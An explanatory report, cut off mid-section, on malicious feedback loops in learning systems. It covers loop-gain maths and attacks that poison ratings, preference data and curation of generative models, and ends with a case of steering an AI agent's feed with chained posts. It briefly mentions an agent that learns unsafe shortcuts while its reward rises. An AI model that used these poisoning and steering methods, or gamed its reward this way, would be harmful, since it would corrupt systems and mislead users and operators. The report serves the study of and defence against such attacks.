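# Malicious feedback loops in AI: how attackers use learning and optimisation to amplify harm over time

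## What a malicious feedback loop is

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output affects its later input. Many machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules, are part of such cycles. For instance, a shop's ranking of products affects what people buy, and the record of those purchases goes into the next ranking. A malicious feedback loop is one that an attacker starts or steers so that the system's own outputs increase or renew a harm. Security researchers have studied attacks on learning systems, while fairness and control researchers have studied feedback loops that run without an attacker, and the two groups have mostly worked separately.

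Suppose an online shop ranks its phone chargers by a score that software calculates each night from ratings, clicks and sales. One seller's badly made charger appears on the third page of results.

1. The seller pays people to post false five-star ratings, and that night's score lifts the charger to the first page.
2. Shoppers who would never have reached the third page now see the charger. Some click on it, and some buy it.
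3. The shop records those clicks and sales. They come from real customers and look like any other customer's.
4. The next night's score takes them in, and the charger stays on the first page or climbs further, with no new false ratings.

The seller acted only at the first step. Honest shoppers and correctly working software carried out the later steps, so deleting the false ratings would not undo the whole effect. But buyers whose chargers overheat will post one-star ratings, which pull the score down again. Whether the effect of the manipulation grows or fades depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a deviation.

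### Positive and negative feedback

A thermostat uses negative feedback, which reduces a deviation from a target. When the room falls below the set temperature, the thermostat turns the heating on until the room warms back up. Positive feedback increases a deviation. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the amplifier makes that sound louder, the microphone picks it up again, and it builds to a howl.

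Calling a loop "positive" or "negative" doesn't mean its result is good or bad. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) complain that writers on machine learning often use the words that way. They cite a survey that calls it a "negative" loop when prison cuts people off from finance and so makes them more likely to reoffend. An engineer would call the same loop positive, because it amplifies. They also warn against equating positive feedback with runaway growth, since many systems have a ceiling, just as the charger can't rise above first place.

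### How learning systems take in data

A machine learning system is built around a model, which turns an input into a prediction or some other output. The system also includes databases, filters and interfaces. Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploiting AI for Attacks* that people often confuse the model with the system, as with ChatGPT, which is a system with a language model as one component. The distinction matters here because a feedback loop usually needs another part of the system to store the model's output, or people's reactions to it, and feed it back to the model.

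A model's outputs most often influence its later behaviour through retraining, when an operator updates the model on newly collected data that those outputs may have shaped. Poisoning means placing misleading material, such as the false five-star ratings, in the data, ratings or memory from which a system learns.

A language model learns from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which, and uses this to generate text. Developers then usually apply preference tuning, which trains the model to produce more of the answers that people rate highly. Anyone who can submit ratings therefore has a small influence over later answers. An AI agent is a system that uses a model, now usually a language model, to carry out tasks over several steps, for example by searching the web, running programs or sending messages. Some agents have persistent memory, which means they keep notes or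 records from one session and use them in later ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) forecasts that agents able to adapt while in use will have a competitive advantage over systems that cannot. If that is right, there will be more places where an output can return as an input.

### The working definition and its conditions

The definition given at the start breaks into three conditions, and a case has to meet all of them.

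- Influence: the attacker can affect some input, such as ratings, training data, web pages or an agent's notes.
- Return: the system's output, or people's reaction to it, comes back as input.
- Reinforcement: what comes back increases the harm, or renews it when it would otherwise have lapsed.

In the charger case, the false ratings are the influence, the recorded clicks and sales are the return, and the higher score is the reinforcement. A feedback loop needs all three. If the shop ranked products by laboratory tests alone, the false ratings would have no effect on the charger's rank. If it collected ratings but ignored clicks and sales, the false ratings would raise the charger's rank once but not keep raising it.

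This is a working definition, because the term has no settled technical meaning and authors use related terms differently. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of systems whose predictions alter what they predict, reports a usage in which positive feedback arises whenever a model's predictions serve as inputs for later ones. That is looser than the engineering definition. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents, has a section on feedback loops that amplify risk, but much of what it describes there involves no attacker. A literature search for "adversarial feedback loop" mostly finds papers about students and loan applicants.

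### Where in a system a loop can form

Pagan and colleagues classify these loops by which part of a decision system the decision changes. They describe the system as a chain that starts with a person who has some real characteristic, such as an interest in a video or the means to repay a loan. The system measures features that stand in for that characteristic, a model uses the features to make a prediction, and a decision follows. Later, an outcome becomes visible and may be added to the data for retraining. A loop exists if the decision changes an earlier part of this chain, and it is named after the part that changes.

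| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | Speech recognition works poorly for non-native speakers; they stop using it, and later recordings come mostly from native speakers |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | The measurements that stand in for those characteristics | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
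| Outcome | The result that the model is trying to predict | A "high risk" prediction brings a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier |
| ML model | The data used to train or check the model | A lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans |

Several of these loops can run at once. The charger's new position changes its recorded sales, which is a feature loop, and changes which products the shop gathers data about, which is an ML model loop.

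To show that the types behave differently, Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with no attacker, 1,000 users in two groups and one item to recommend. The platform showed the item to users whose predicted interest passed a threshold, and it retrained its model after every round. With a sampling loop, users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and did not recover. With an outcome loop, users became more likely to click if they got the recommendation and less likely if they did not. The model's predictions drifted about 0.2 above one group's true interest and 0.2 below the other's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a feature loop, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest, but after 50,000 steps of fresh observations the error had almost disappeared.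 A feedback loop is therefore not a defect in itself, and a malicious one can use the same mechanism that corrects errors elsewhere.

### Strategic behaviour and malice

Pagan and colleagues use the term "adversarial feedback loops" for loops in which the people a system judges react strategically to its decisions to get better ones. Despite the similar name, these are different from the malicious feedback loops this report covers. For example, when a college publishes its admission rule, applicants study harder or buy test coaching that improves little except their score. A borrower opens extra credit lines because the scoring formula rewards them. Most people would call this gaming the system, and some would consider it sensible.

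Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), reprints the published version of the classification. According to a footnote in that version, "adversarial" describes a mismatch between the goals of a strategic person and those of the decision-maker, and "does not inherently imply malicious intent". The published version also adds an adversarial case of the ML model loop, algorithmic collective action, in which a group of people coordinate what they put into the training data to steer the model. Baumann proposes such coordination as a way for listeners to win emerging musicians a fairer share of recommendations on streaming platforms.

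The musicians' supporters and the charger's seller use similar methods, putting coordinated signals into data that a system will learn from. One of them is malicious because of its aim and the harm it causes, which can't be identified by examining how the loop works. People will disagree about what counts as harm in some cases, so they will also disagree about how to apply a working definition that includes the word "harm".

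Pagan and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their account of feedback loops, which they attribute to the dynamics of repeated decisions rather than malicious outside manipulation. They do note that data poisoning is closely related to the ML model loop, since both change the training data. In this report, a malicious feedback loop is one in which an attacker introduces the first distortion and the system's ordinary dynamics sustain it.

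### What falls outside the definition

The simplest case to exclude is a one-off deception, which security researchers call evasion. For example, a spammer misspells the words that a filter looks for, and the message gets through. This does not meet the condition of return, because the filter does not change. It would meet the condition if the filter later retrained on delivered mail as examples of legitimate mail, because the message that got through would then help later ones get through.

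Poisoning that persists without growing is a feedback loop only if the system's own outputs renew it. Schröer and colleagues describe a malware detector that accepts malicious programs as legitimate because an attacker has filled its training set with altered samples. The fault can last for years, but only because nobody has repaired it, since the detector's outputs do nothing to sustain it. By contrast, if an agent reads a false note, acts on it and then writes a new note repeating the falsehood, deleting the old note no longer removes the falsehood. This is what "renew" means in the definition, and such a loop can be malicious even if the harm never grows.

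*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) is a borderline case. It describes an attack in which an ordinary user prompts a language model for varying answers and gives high ratings to the ones they want. Preference tuning on those ratings then makes the model keep giving such answers, even in unrelated conversations. A few hundred examples had measurable effects, even when mixed with honest ratings. The model's own output returns as training data, but the paper shows that the change lasts after tuning, not that it grows. For it to grow, the altered answers would have to attract more high ratings and push the next round of tuning in the same direction.

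Some harmful loops are unintended. If police departments send patrols where software predicts crime, they record more crime there, and the software uses those records to send patrols back. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes a similar loop in which an agent that learns from biased or noisy feedback may settle into unsafe shortcuts, and its measured reward keeps rising while the side effects get worse. These loops can do as much harm as an attack and may need a similar remedy, but they aren't malicious because no attacker influences them. The survey also mentions a mixed case, in which an agent learns from logs of its own use and those logs contain hostile web content. If an attacker planted that content to influence what the agent learns, the loop would count as malicious even though somebody else built it.

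### Attackers who exploit learning and attackers who learn

So far, the target has been the one learning, but an attacker can learn too. Schröer and colleagues distinguish adversarial AI, the study of AI as the target of attacks, from offensive AI, the use of AI to attack something, which may or may not be another AI system. They date the first work on offensive AI to 2008, when researchers proposed using machine learning to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. Both the puzzles and the programs that solve them have since become more elaborate.

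An attacker's program can have its own feedback loop if it sends a message, records whether the message got past a filter, and uses that record to write the next one. This is a loop even if the filter learns nothing. The "system" in the working definition is then the attacker's program, and the output that returns to it is the record of its successes and failures. An operator can protect its own training data, but against an attacker's learning it can only limit what each attempt reveals.

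The two can also occur together. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) imagine a company that hires people to choose the wrong images on a rival's platform, knowing that the rival will retrain its image generator on the images users choose. The company trains a model of what real users like, uses it to calculate which choices would mislead the rival most, and repeats the calculation as the rival's generator changes.

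### Testing a loop and testing a link

Showing that each step of a loop is possible is much easier than showing that the whole loop runs. One experiment may show that false ratings move a ranking, and another that a high position brings clicks, without anyone having checked whether those clicks are enough to hold the position. Each of these is a single-link test, which measures one step. A closed-loop test feeds the system's altered output back into it for at least one more round. Pagan and colleagues ran a closed-loop test on a simulated platform, but it included no attacker.

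Wei and Zhang ran such a loop with an attacker, using simulated users who ranked kinds of picture in a fixed order. In every round the generator produced 50,000 images, a selection step kept 25,000, and the next generator trained on those. When no preferences were altered, the average reward, a score for how well the images matched the users' taste, rose from round to round. When the attacker reversed 20 per cent of the preference comparisons, chosen by calculation, the average reward kept falling, and the generator ended up producing mainly the pictures that users liked least. The attack continued throughout, so we don't know from this experiment what the loop would have done if the attacker had stopped, as the charger's seller did.

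The same paper compares methods of attack after one round of retraining. Honest selection gave an average reward of 6.36, and the attacks gave between 5.47 and 5.65. The comparison tests only a single link in the loop, so it shows that the attacks lower the reward after one round but not which would do the most damage after ten.

Short tests can even get the direction of an effect wrong. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) gives the example of long-term smokers, who become irritable and gain weight when they stop for two weeks, so a two-week trial would make smoking look beneficial. The paper discusses experiments on social media users, where feedback between people and platforms may likewise make early effects a poor guide to later ones. A short test of an attack on a learning system may overestimate an effect that fades as honest data come in, or miss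 one that is too weak to notice in a single round but builds up over many.

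## When a small manipulation grows and when it dies out

The simplest model of a feedback loop is a single equation:

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + u

Here x(t) is the size of the deviation after t rounds, g is the loop gain, and u is the push the attacker adds in each round. Suppose the deviation starts at zero and u is 1. With a gain of 0.8, the deviation goes 1, 1.8, 2.44 and so on, and approaches 5 without passing it. With a gain of 1.1, it passes 57 after 20 rounds and keeps rising.

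Old pushes fade when the gain g is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. At a gain of 0.8, a push from ten rounds ago has shrunk to about a tenth of its original size. If each push has size u, the total levels off at u/(1 − g), where each new push just replaces what fades. At a gain of 1.1, a push from ten rounds ago has grown to 2.6 times its original size. If the attacker stops, the deviation halves about every three rounds at a gain of 0.8, but keeps growing by a tenth every round at a gain of 1.1.

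A gain below 1 can still cause harm. At 0.8, the loop turns a steady push into a deviation five times as large, and at 0.95, into one twenty times as large. But the attacker has to keep pushing to maintain the deviation, which costs money and gives the operator more chances to notice.

### Delay and saturation

The equation assumes that each round's output comes back in the next round, but a round may last one night for a shop's ranking and several months for a rarely retrained model. Delay in a positive feedback loop mostly slows the growth. At a gain of 1.1, a deviation doubles in just over seven rounds, which takes about a week if each round lasts a night and nearly two years if each lasts three months.

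Delay can stop negative feedback from removing an error. Suppose that each round an operator measures how far a score is above its proper level and subtracts that amount. If the measurement is current, an error of 10 disappears in one round. If it is one round old, the error goes 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and keeps repeating, because the operator is correcting an error that has already changed. A stronger correction based on the same old measurement would make the swings grow.

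Growth also has limits, such as first place for the charger or 100 per cent of a model's output. As the deviation approaches a limit, each trip around the loop multiplies it by less, until it comes back the same size, which is called saturation. The gain when the deviation is near zero therefore determines whether a small manipulation grows, but not how large it becomes. An investigator who arrives after saturation will see no growth, even though the loop is still holding the charger in place.

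If the position lasts after the attacker leaves, the system is locked in. For the charger, that would mean first place brings in enough sales to keep it there.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

The operator of a learning system does not start out knowing the value of g. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) derived an upper limit on g for models that retrain on data their own predictions have influenced.

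One of their examples reduces to the equation above. A model predicts a coin flip from a feature that is either +1 or −1. The feature tilts the coin by μ, and the prediction of a model of strength θ tilts it by a further εθ. A model fitted to the resulting flips learns the total tilt, so retraining gives θ(t+1) = εθ(t) + μ, with ε as the loop gain and μ as the push. With repeated retraining, θ settles at μ/(1 − ε). If μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.25, θ settles at about 0.27. The model then describes the coin correctly, because its own predictions have raised the tilt to that level.

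For models with many parameters, the limit depends on three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit.
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss (the error score that training minimises) changes when the data or the parameters change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss. If the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, a shift in the data moves the best model only a little.

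Take two models a distance d apart and retrain each on the data it gives rise to. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the new models are at most (εβ/γ)·d apart. So if

ε < γ/β

the distance shrinks in every round, and repeated retraining converges to one stable model wherever it starts. In words, retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model, compared with how firmly the data pin the model down.

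If an attacker poisons the data only once, later rounds of retraining erase the effect. But the theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same data, and continued poisoning breaks that assumption or moves the stable point. If every round of poisoning shifts the retrained model by up to δ, the total shift can approach δ/(1 − εβ/γ), by the same calculation that turned 1 into 5.

The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues built cases in which retraining never settles once ε reaches γ/β, but other systems can settle well above it. They also ran a simulation, with no attacker, based on 18,357 real credit records. A bank repeatedly retrained its scoring model while applicants adjusted three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and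 diverged when they responded very strongly. With the bank's settings, the theorem required ε to be below about 0.02, and 0.01 was the only tested value that met this. A variant that moved the model one small step per round also settled for small values of ε, although none of them met the stricter condition for that variant.

Strong convexity also fails for the parameters of most neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces it with a requirement on the network's predictions and derives a similar rule, in which a product of sensitivity and steepness, divided by curvature, must stay below 1. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that if an assumption fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed. Retraining may still converge in that case.

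Retraining can also converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is also the worst one available, once its effect on the data is counted. This happens when ε is above γ/2β, so retraining reliably converges to the worst model when ε is between γ/2β and γ/β. An operator who sees that a model has stopped changing can't conclude that nobody has manipulated it.

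### Errors that shrink or spread

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, follow the whole distribution of a model's errors instead of its parameters. They write the distribution of the data at round t as fₜ, and treat one trip round the loop (sampling, training, predicting and mixing the predictions back into the data) as a map Dₜ, so that fₜ₊₁ = Dₜ(fₜ). For the main theorem, fₜ describes the errors, meaning the differences between recorded outcomes and predictions, and has to stay under an envelope:

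fₜ(x) ≤ ψₜⁿ·|h(ψₜ·x)|

Here n is the number of dimensions, h is a fixed function with a finite integral, and ψₜ is a number that sets the envelope's width. Doubling ψₜ makes the envelope half as wide and correspondingly taller. The errors shrink to zero if ψₜ grows without limit, and spread out without limit if ψₜ falls to zero. When the distribution follows the envelope's scaling exactly and ψₜ settles at a constant, the distribution stops changing.

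If the loop also works the same way every round, ψₜ takes the form aᵗ. Each round then multiplies the width of the errors by 1/a, so 1/a is the loop gain of the error.

When a model's errors collapse to zero, it can mean that the model is being tested on its own output. Suppose sellers adopt a pricing model's estimates as their prices. The next round of data consists largely of those estimates, and the model predicts them almost perfectly whether or not they were sensible. Veprikov and colleagues call this case a positive feedback loop even though the measured error shrinks. The model's influence over its own data grows, but to an operator who watches only the error, the model will seem to improve.

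The experiments tested a closed loop without an attacker, using linear regression models on two synthetic data sets of 2,000 items. The program gradually replaced recorded outcomes with the model's predictions, in some runs with added noise. When it replaced every outcome with an exact prediction, the errors collapsed towards zero. When it replaced every outcome but added noise well above the model's recent error, the errors spread out. When it replaced only one outcome in ten, with noise close to the recent error, the distribution of errors hardly changed. The results match the theorem, but we can't tell from such simple models which case a large commercial system would fall into.

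### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Confidence can circulate in the same way. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers a language model and N − 1 users who are all estimating an unknown quantity. In each round, every user takes a new, noisy measurement and combines it with the model's estimate, and the model combines the estimates of all the users. A user's own belief comes back through the model, so the user counts it again as if it were independent evidence.

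Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives to each user's stated confidence and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the model's. Each trip from the users to the model and back multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges to the truth. If it is above 1, the probability of ending at the truth is zero, because the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they never correct the mistakes from the first few rounds. With 100 users, the factor exceeds 1 whenever both weights exceed 0.1.

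Qiu and colleagues simulated this closed loop 15 times at each of three gain settings. At 0.9 the group converged on the truth, at 1.0 it moved towards the truth but was overconfident, and at 1.1 every run ended at a false value. They mention forces that would lower the gain in practice, such as fact-checking and people's tendency to give each voice less weight in a larger group. The model has no attacker, but its mechanism suggests that above the threshold an attacker would gain most by distorting the earliest rounds. They did not test this.

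### Honest and malicious users choosing together

Wei and Zhang include the attacker in their equations. In each round, a generative model shows users K of its outputs, the users choose one, and the next model trains on the choices. An honest user chooses an output x with probability proportional to a weight w(x). A fraction φ of users are malicious and use a different weight, m(x). In the paper, each weight is e raised to the power of a reward.

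Their Lemma 3.1 gives the next model's output. The derivation has four steps.

1. A model trained perfectly on the chosen outputs produces each kind of output as often as users chose it, so the task is to find how often they choose x.
2. Output x can appear in any of K positions, and the current model produces it with probability pₜ(x). If all the users were honest, the next probability would therefore be K·pₜ(x) times the average chance that x wins against K − 1 other outputs.
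3. That chance is w(x) divided by the total weight of the K outputs. When K is large, the total comes close to K·W, where W is the average honest weight of the model's current output. The two Ks cancel and leave pₜ(x)·w(x)/W.
4. Malicious users contribute pₜ(x)·m(x)/M in the same way, where M is the average malicious weight. Combining the two groups in proportion gives the lemma:

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · [(1 − φ)·w(x)/W + φ·m(x)/M]

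The term in square brackets is the loop gain for output x. It changes from round to round because W and M depend on what the model currently produces. This dependence is how the equation represents saturation.

To see whether the model is getting better or worse for honest users, we can follow W. For large K the lemma gives:

new W = W + (1 − φ)·Var(w)/W + φ·Cov(w, m)/M

The variance, Var(w), measures how much the outputs differ in their appeal to honest users. It can't be negative, so honest selection never lowers W. The covariance, Cov(w, m), is positive if malicious users tend to favour what honest users favour, and negative if they tend to favour the opposite. Wei and Zhang prove upper and lower bounds of this form for any K, and conclude that the loop is robust when the covariance is zero or positive. When it's negative, convergence to what honest users want is no longer certain. Even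 then, the attack lowers W only if the last term outweighs the one before it.

### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration based on Lemma 3.1, not data. Suppose a model produces only two kinds of output, good and bad. Honest users weight good to bad 2 to 1, and malicious users weight them 1 to 10. If b is the share of bad output, the lemma becomes:

new b = b · [(1 − φ)/(2 − b) + 10φ/(1 + 9b)]

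When bad output is very rare, b is close to zero and the bracket is close to 0.5 + 9.5φ. This exceeds 1 only if φ, the share of malicious users, is greater than 1/19, or 5.3 per cent. Rare bad output dies out if φ is below that threshold, and if φ is above it, bad output grows until b reaches (19φ − 1)/9, where the bracket has fallen to 1.

| Malicious users | Loop gain when bad output is rare | Long-run share of bad output |
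|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.975 | 0% |
| 10% | 1.45 | 10% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 31% |
| 50% | 5.25 | 94% |

The covariance is negative in every row, but at 5 per cent the honest users still outweigh the manipulation, which slowly dies out. With a gain of 0.975, a rare bad output takes about 27 rounds to halve in frequency, so someone running a short test could easily mistake a manipulation that is dying out for one that has stabilised.

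At 20 per cent, a bad output that starts with a 1 per cent share rises to 2.2, 4.6 and 8.4 per cent in the first three rounds. After eight rounds it is at 26 per cent and growing by less than a tenth per round. If the attack stops once the share has settled at 31 per cent, only honest choices remain, and the share falls to 18, 10 and 5 per cent over the next three rounds. In this example, the loop makes the harm much larger while the attack lasts but does not keep it going afterwards.

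### What the image experiments found

Wei and Zhang ran the experiment described earlier, in which the attacker reversed 20 per cent of the preference comparisons, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The simulated users liked aeroplanes best and cars next. The generator produced more and more aeroplanes when selection was honest, but came to produce mostly horses, ships and frogs under the calculated attack.

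Reversing the same share of comparisons at random had no consistent effect. In one run the average reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, in another it was still rising late in the run, and in a third it gradually fell. Since the share was the same each time, the effect depended heavily on which comparisons the attacker reversed. In the calculated attack, the attacker searched for reversals that would make the covariance as negative as possible, with a penalty for departing noticeably from real preferences.

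The attack also worked on CIFAR-100, where the generator shifted towards the 40 classes, out of 100, that users liked least. Image quality did not drop much in the CIFAR-10 runs, so an operator who checked only whether the pictures looked right would probably have missed the attack.

These are closed-loop tests with an attacker, which is rare in this field, but they don't test Lemma 3.1 directly. The lemma's φ is a share of users, whereas the 20 per cent in the experiments is a share of comparisons, and a scoring model trained on the altered comparisons then selected the images. The experiments therefore can't be used to check the 31 per cent in the worked example. Wei and Zhang also point out that their theory assumes each round of training finds the best possible fit, and that their attacker knows what proportion of the reversals will get through. Real attackers may not know that proportion,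 or the tastes of the rival's users, which the set-up also requires them to know.

### Mixing in real data

Wei and Zhang studied whether developers can protect a model by adding real data, which the loop hasn't changed, to every round of training. They proved that W can't fall below its value for the real data plus a term proportional to φ and to the lowest covariance reached in any round. As long as the covariance stays positive, the model therefore remains better for honest users than the real data alone. If the covariance turns negative, the bound no longer guarantees this.

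W itself may not drop when its lower bound does, so the result removes a guarantee of safety without proving that the attack succeeds. More encouragingly, the loss the formula allows shrinks as the share of real data increases.

In experiments, Wei and Zhang mixed real CIFAR-10 images into the training data under attack. The generator's output moved towards the mix of classes in the real data, but not towards the classes that users preferred. They found much the same with synthetic points in eight clusters, even with half the comparisons reversed by the attacker and a large amount of real data added. They conclude that real data fail as a defence. That seems right if the aim is to give users what they prefer, but too harsh if the aim is to keep the model from drifting far from the real world.

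In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) calculate how much outside data is enough to make the same kind of loop stable when users' tastes differ and there is no attacker. With no outside data, the loop converges, but a small change in the rewards can lead it to a very different end point. If outside data make up more than 1 − 1/K of each round's training data, where K is the number of outputs users choose from, the loop converges to a single end point, and small changes in the rewards have only a limited effect on it. The share must therefore exceed half for two outputs and three quarters for four to meet this condition. The condition is sufficient, so smaller shares may also work.

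### When recovery fails

In the worked example, the good output recovers because honest users nearly double its share each round when it is rare. They can do this only if the model still produces it sometimes, because they can't choose an output they never see. Lemma 3.1 multiplies the current share by the loop gain, so a share of zero stays at zero however large the gain.

A shrinking share of good output can reach zero in practice, though not on paper, because a model produces a finite number of outputs. If good output falls to one in a million and the model makes 50,000 images per round, there is a 95 per cent chance that a round contains no good images. The next model then trains without a single good example. It might still produce one occasionally by generalising from similar images, but honest selection no longer has a dependable supply to amplify. Model collapse, the loss of quality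 or variety under repeated training on synthetic data, can remove rare outputs even without an attacker. Outside data prevent this by supplying good examples however few the model produces. If a tenth of the training data comes from outside and half of that is good, at least 5 per cent of each round's training data is good, whatever the users choose.

Recovery also depends on honest users continuing to want the good output. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that tastes are fixed and let users' preferences drift in each round towards whatever the generator currently produces. When training uses only outputs that users have chosen, any single output can take over completely and preferences then settle on it too, which they call "winner lock-in". Their proof requires that the output already makes up more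 than three quarters of what the model generates and that users' tastes already lie close to it. With a large enough share of outside data, the system instead converges to the same end point wherever it starts.

Wei and colleagues include no attacker, but their result makes the recovery in the worked example less certain. The fall from 31 to 5 per cent in three rounds assumed that honest users still preferred good output to bad by 2 to 1 when the attack ended. If months of bad output had shifted that preference to 1 to 1, the share would stay at 31 per cent, and if users had come to prefer the bad output even slightly, it would rise again with no malicious users left.

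## Fake engagement in ranking and recommendation systems

A platform that recommends videos has to place each new one before it has data on how people will react. Its ranker, the model that orders posts by predicted interest, therefore relies heavily on the first reactions. An attacker can supply these by having coordinated accounts watch, like or comment on a video soon after it appears. The loop then runs much as it did for the phone charger. The ranker treats the fake activity as interest, so the platform shows the video to more people. Their genuine reactions soon outnumber the fake ones and drive the next prediction.

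Early signals count most because the ranker has little other data. If 100 people have seen a new video and five have liked it, ten fake accounts that watch and like it raise the share of viewers who like it from 5 to nearly 14 per cent. If the same accounts wait until the video has 10,000 views and 500 likes, they raise the share only from 5 to 5.1 per cent. The early score also determines which videos are shown to more people. Those extra viewers may correct an inflated score, but a video whose score is too low may never get enough viewers to correct it.

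Suppose the boosted video is then shown to 2,000 more people, who like it at the old rate of 5 per cent. They add 100 likes, so only 10 of its 115 likes are false. If the ranker uses total likes, the video is far ahead of a rival that still has five, and its lead brings in more viewers. If the ranker divides likes by views, the video falls back to about 5.5 per cent and loses most of its advantage. Dividing by views is a form of negative feedback, but it works only if people's reactions don't depend on how popular the video already looks.

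The same loop runs without an attacker. In November 2026 the European Commission published preliminary findings on TikTok's For You feed of recommended videos. StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok* quotes the Commission as saying that the system treats repeated views and likes as signs of interest and recommends more of the same. The Commission also found that the "Not interested" button may not change the feed enough, because the system prioritises watch time over what users say they want. TikTok rejects the findings and says they misrepresent how its platform works, according to Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026). If the Commission is right, users have only a weak way to correct the feed, whether or not someone has manipulated it.

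### How people react to a false score

People exploited the habit of following a crowd long before ranking systems existed. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the examples of claques, people hired to applaud or heckle at the theatre, and shill bidders, who push up the price at an auction on the seller's behalf. Following others can be sensible, as when a visitor to an unfamiliar city picks the busy restaurant over the empty one, but it also means that people can be drawn to something because its popularity was faked.

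*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes a randomised experiment on a social news site where users vote each other's comments up or down. The researchers added random votes to thousands of comments, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports, and tracked how those comments fared.

Muchnik and colleagues found that a false upvote on a comment made later positive ratings 32 per cent more likely, and the effect accumulated until final ratings were 25 per cent higher. False downvotes didn't have the opposite effect, because users corrected them. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the herding to changed opinions, more people voting and a general tendency on the site to vote up. That tendency would favour false upvotes over false downvotes, so the asymmetry might not hold on a site where people mostly complain. Correction also depends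 on people seeing the comment, so few readers will correct a false downvote if the site hides comments with low scores.

The experiment included the full feedback loop, since each real vote changed the score that the next reader saw. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a comment's early history affects where it ends up. But the 25 per cent figure doesn't measure loop gain. Votes add up and don't expire, so an early boost can leave a higher total even if its influence on later voters has died out.

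In the video example, a 32 per cent rise in people's willingness to like a video would raise the like rate from 5 per cent to 6.6 per cent. Dividing likes by views would then remove only part of the false advantage. The 32 per cent figure comes from comments on one site in the early 2010s, so the example illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict what would happen on a video platform.

On Reddit, votes affect which posts people see as well as what they think of them. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes an experiment there by the computer scientists Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger. Every two minutes for five months, their program took the newest post and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, sometimes after a delay of up to an hour. The researchers concluded that sites need countermeasures against people who use such votes to influence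 what others read.

### Which songs recovered

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested a much larger manipulation than a planted vote, using an online "music market" where people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. An earlier music-market experiment, described by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, had 14,341 participants, some of whom could see what previous participants had chosen. The stronger this social influence was, the more unequal and unpredictable the songs' success became, although the best songs rarely did poorly.

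In the 2008 experiment, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. After that, downloads by the 12,207 participants determined the songs' popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run. Popularity also matched the songs' appeal less closely than before, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall.

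In this closed-loop test, the effect of the manipulation could continue after the push ended, as it does for the charger's seller. An attacker could therefore expect a lasting gain from lifting an average song above other average songs, but only a temporary one from lifting it above an excellent song. The drop in downloads means the manipulation also harms the platform, even if the platform never notices it.

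*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number resist and choose what is best. Their choices give others a reason to do the same, and the better option gains support until it leads. Suppose a false favourite starts 1,000 downloads ahead of a better song. If 60 of every 100 new listeners download the better song and 40 download the leader, the better song catches up after 5,000 listeners, but it never catches up if those shares are reversed.

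A ranking cannot recover if nobody comes across the better song, and a feed that shows ten posts out of thousands may never show it. A generative model that has stopped producing good output has a similar problem.

### Steering the feed of an AI agent

In a personalised feed, each user's likes affect what that user sees next, so every user has a separate feedback loop. An attacker can steer one of these loops by writing the right posts, without faking any likes. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) studies such an attack on AI agents that browse and like posts on a person's behalf.

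They used OASIS, a simulated social platform that turns each post and each user's profile into a list of numbers and calculates how similar any two of them are, with 1 as the closest match. The simplified version in the study scores posts as follows:

score = similarity to profile × (1 + average similarity to recently liked posts)

By default, "recently liked" means the last five likes. Each like therefore raises the scores of similar posts, which makes the agent more likely to see and like more of them. The attacker publishes a chain of posts at once. The first group closely matches the user's profile, and each later group matches it a little less. Likes for one group raise the scores of the next, until the feed recommends posts that would never have qualified without the earlier likes.

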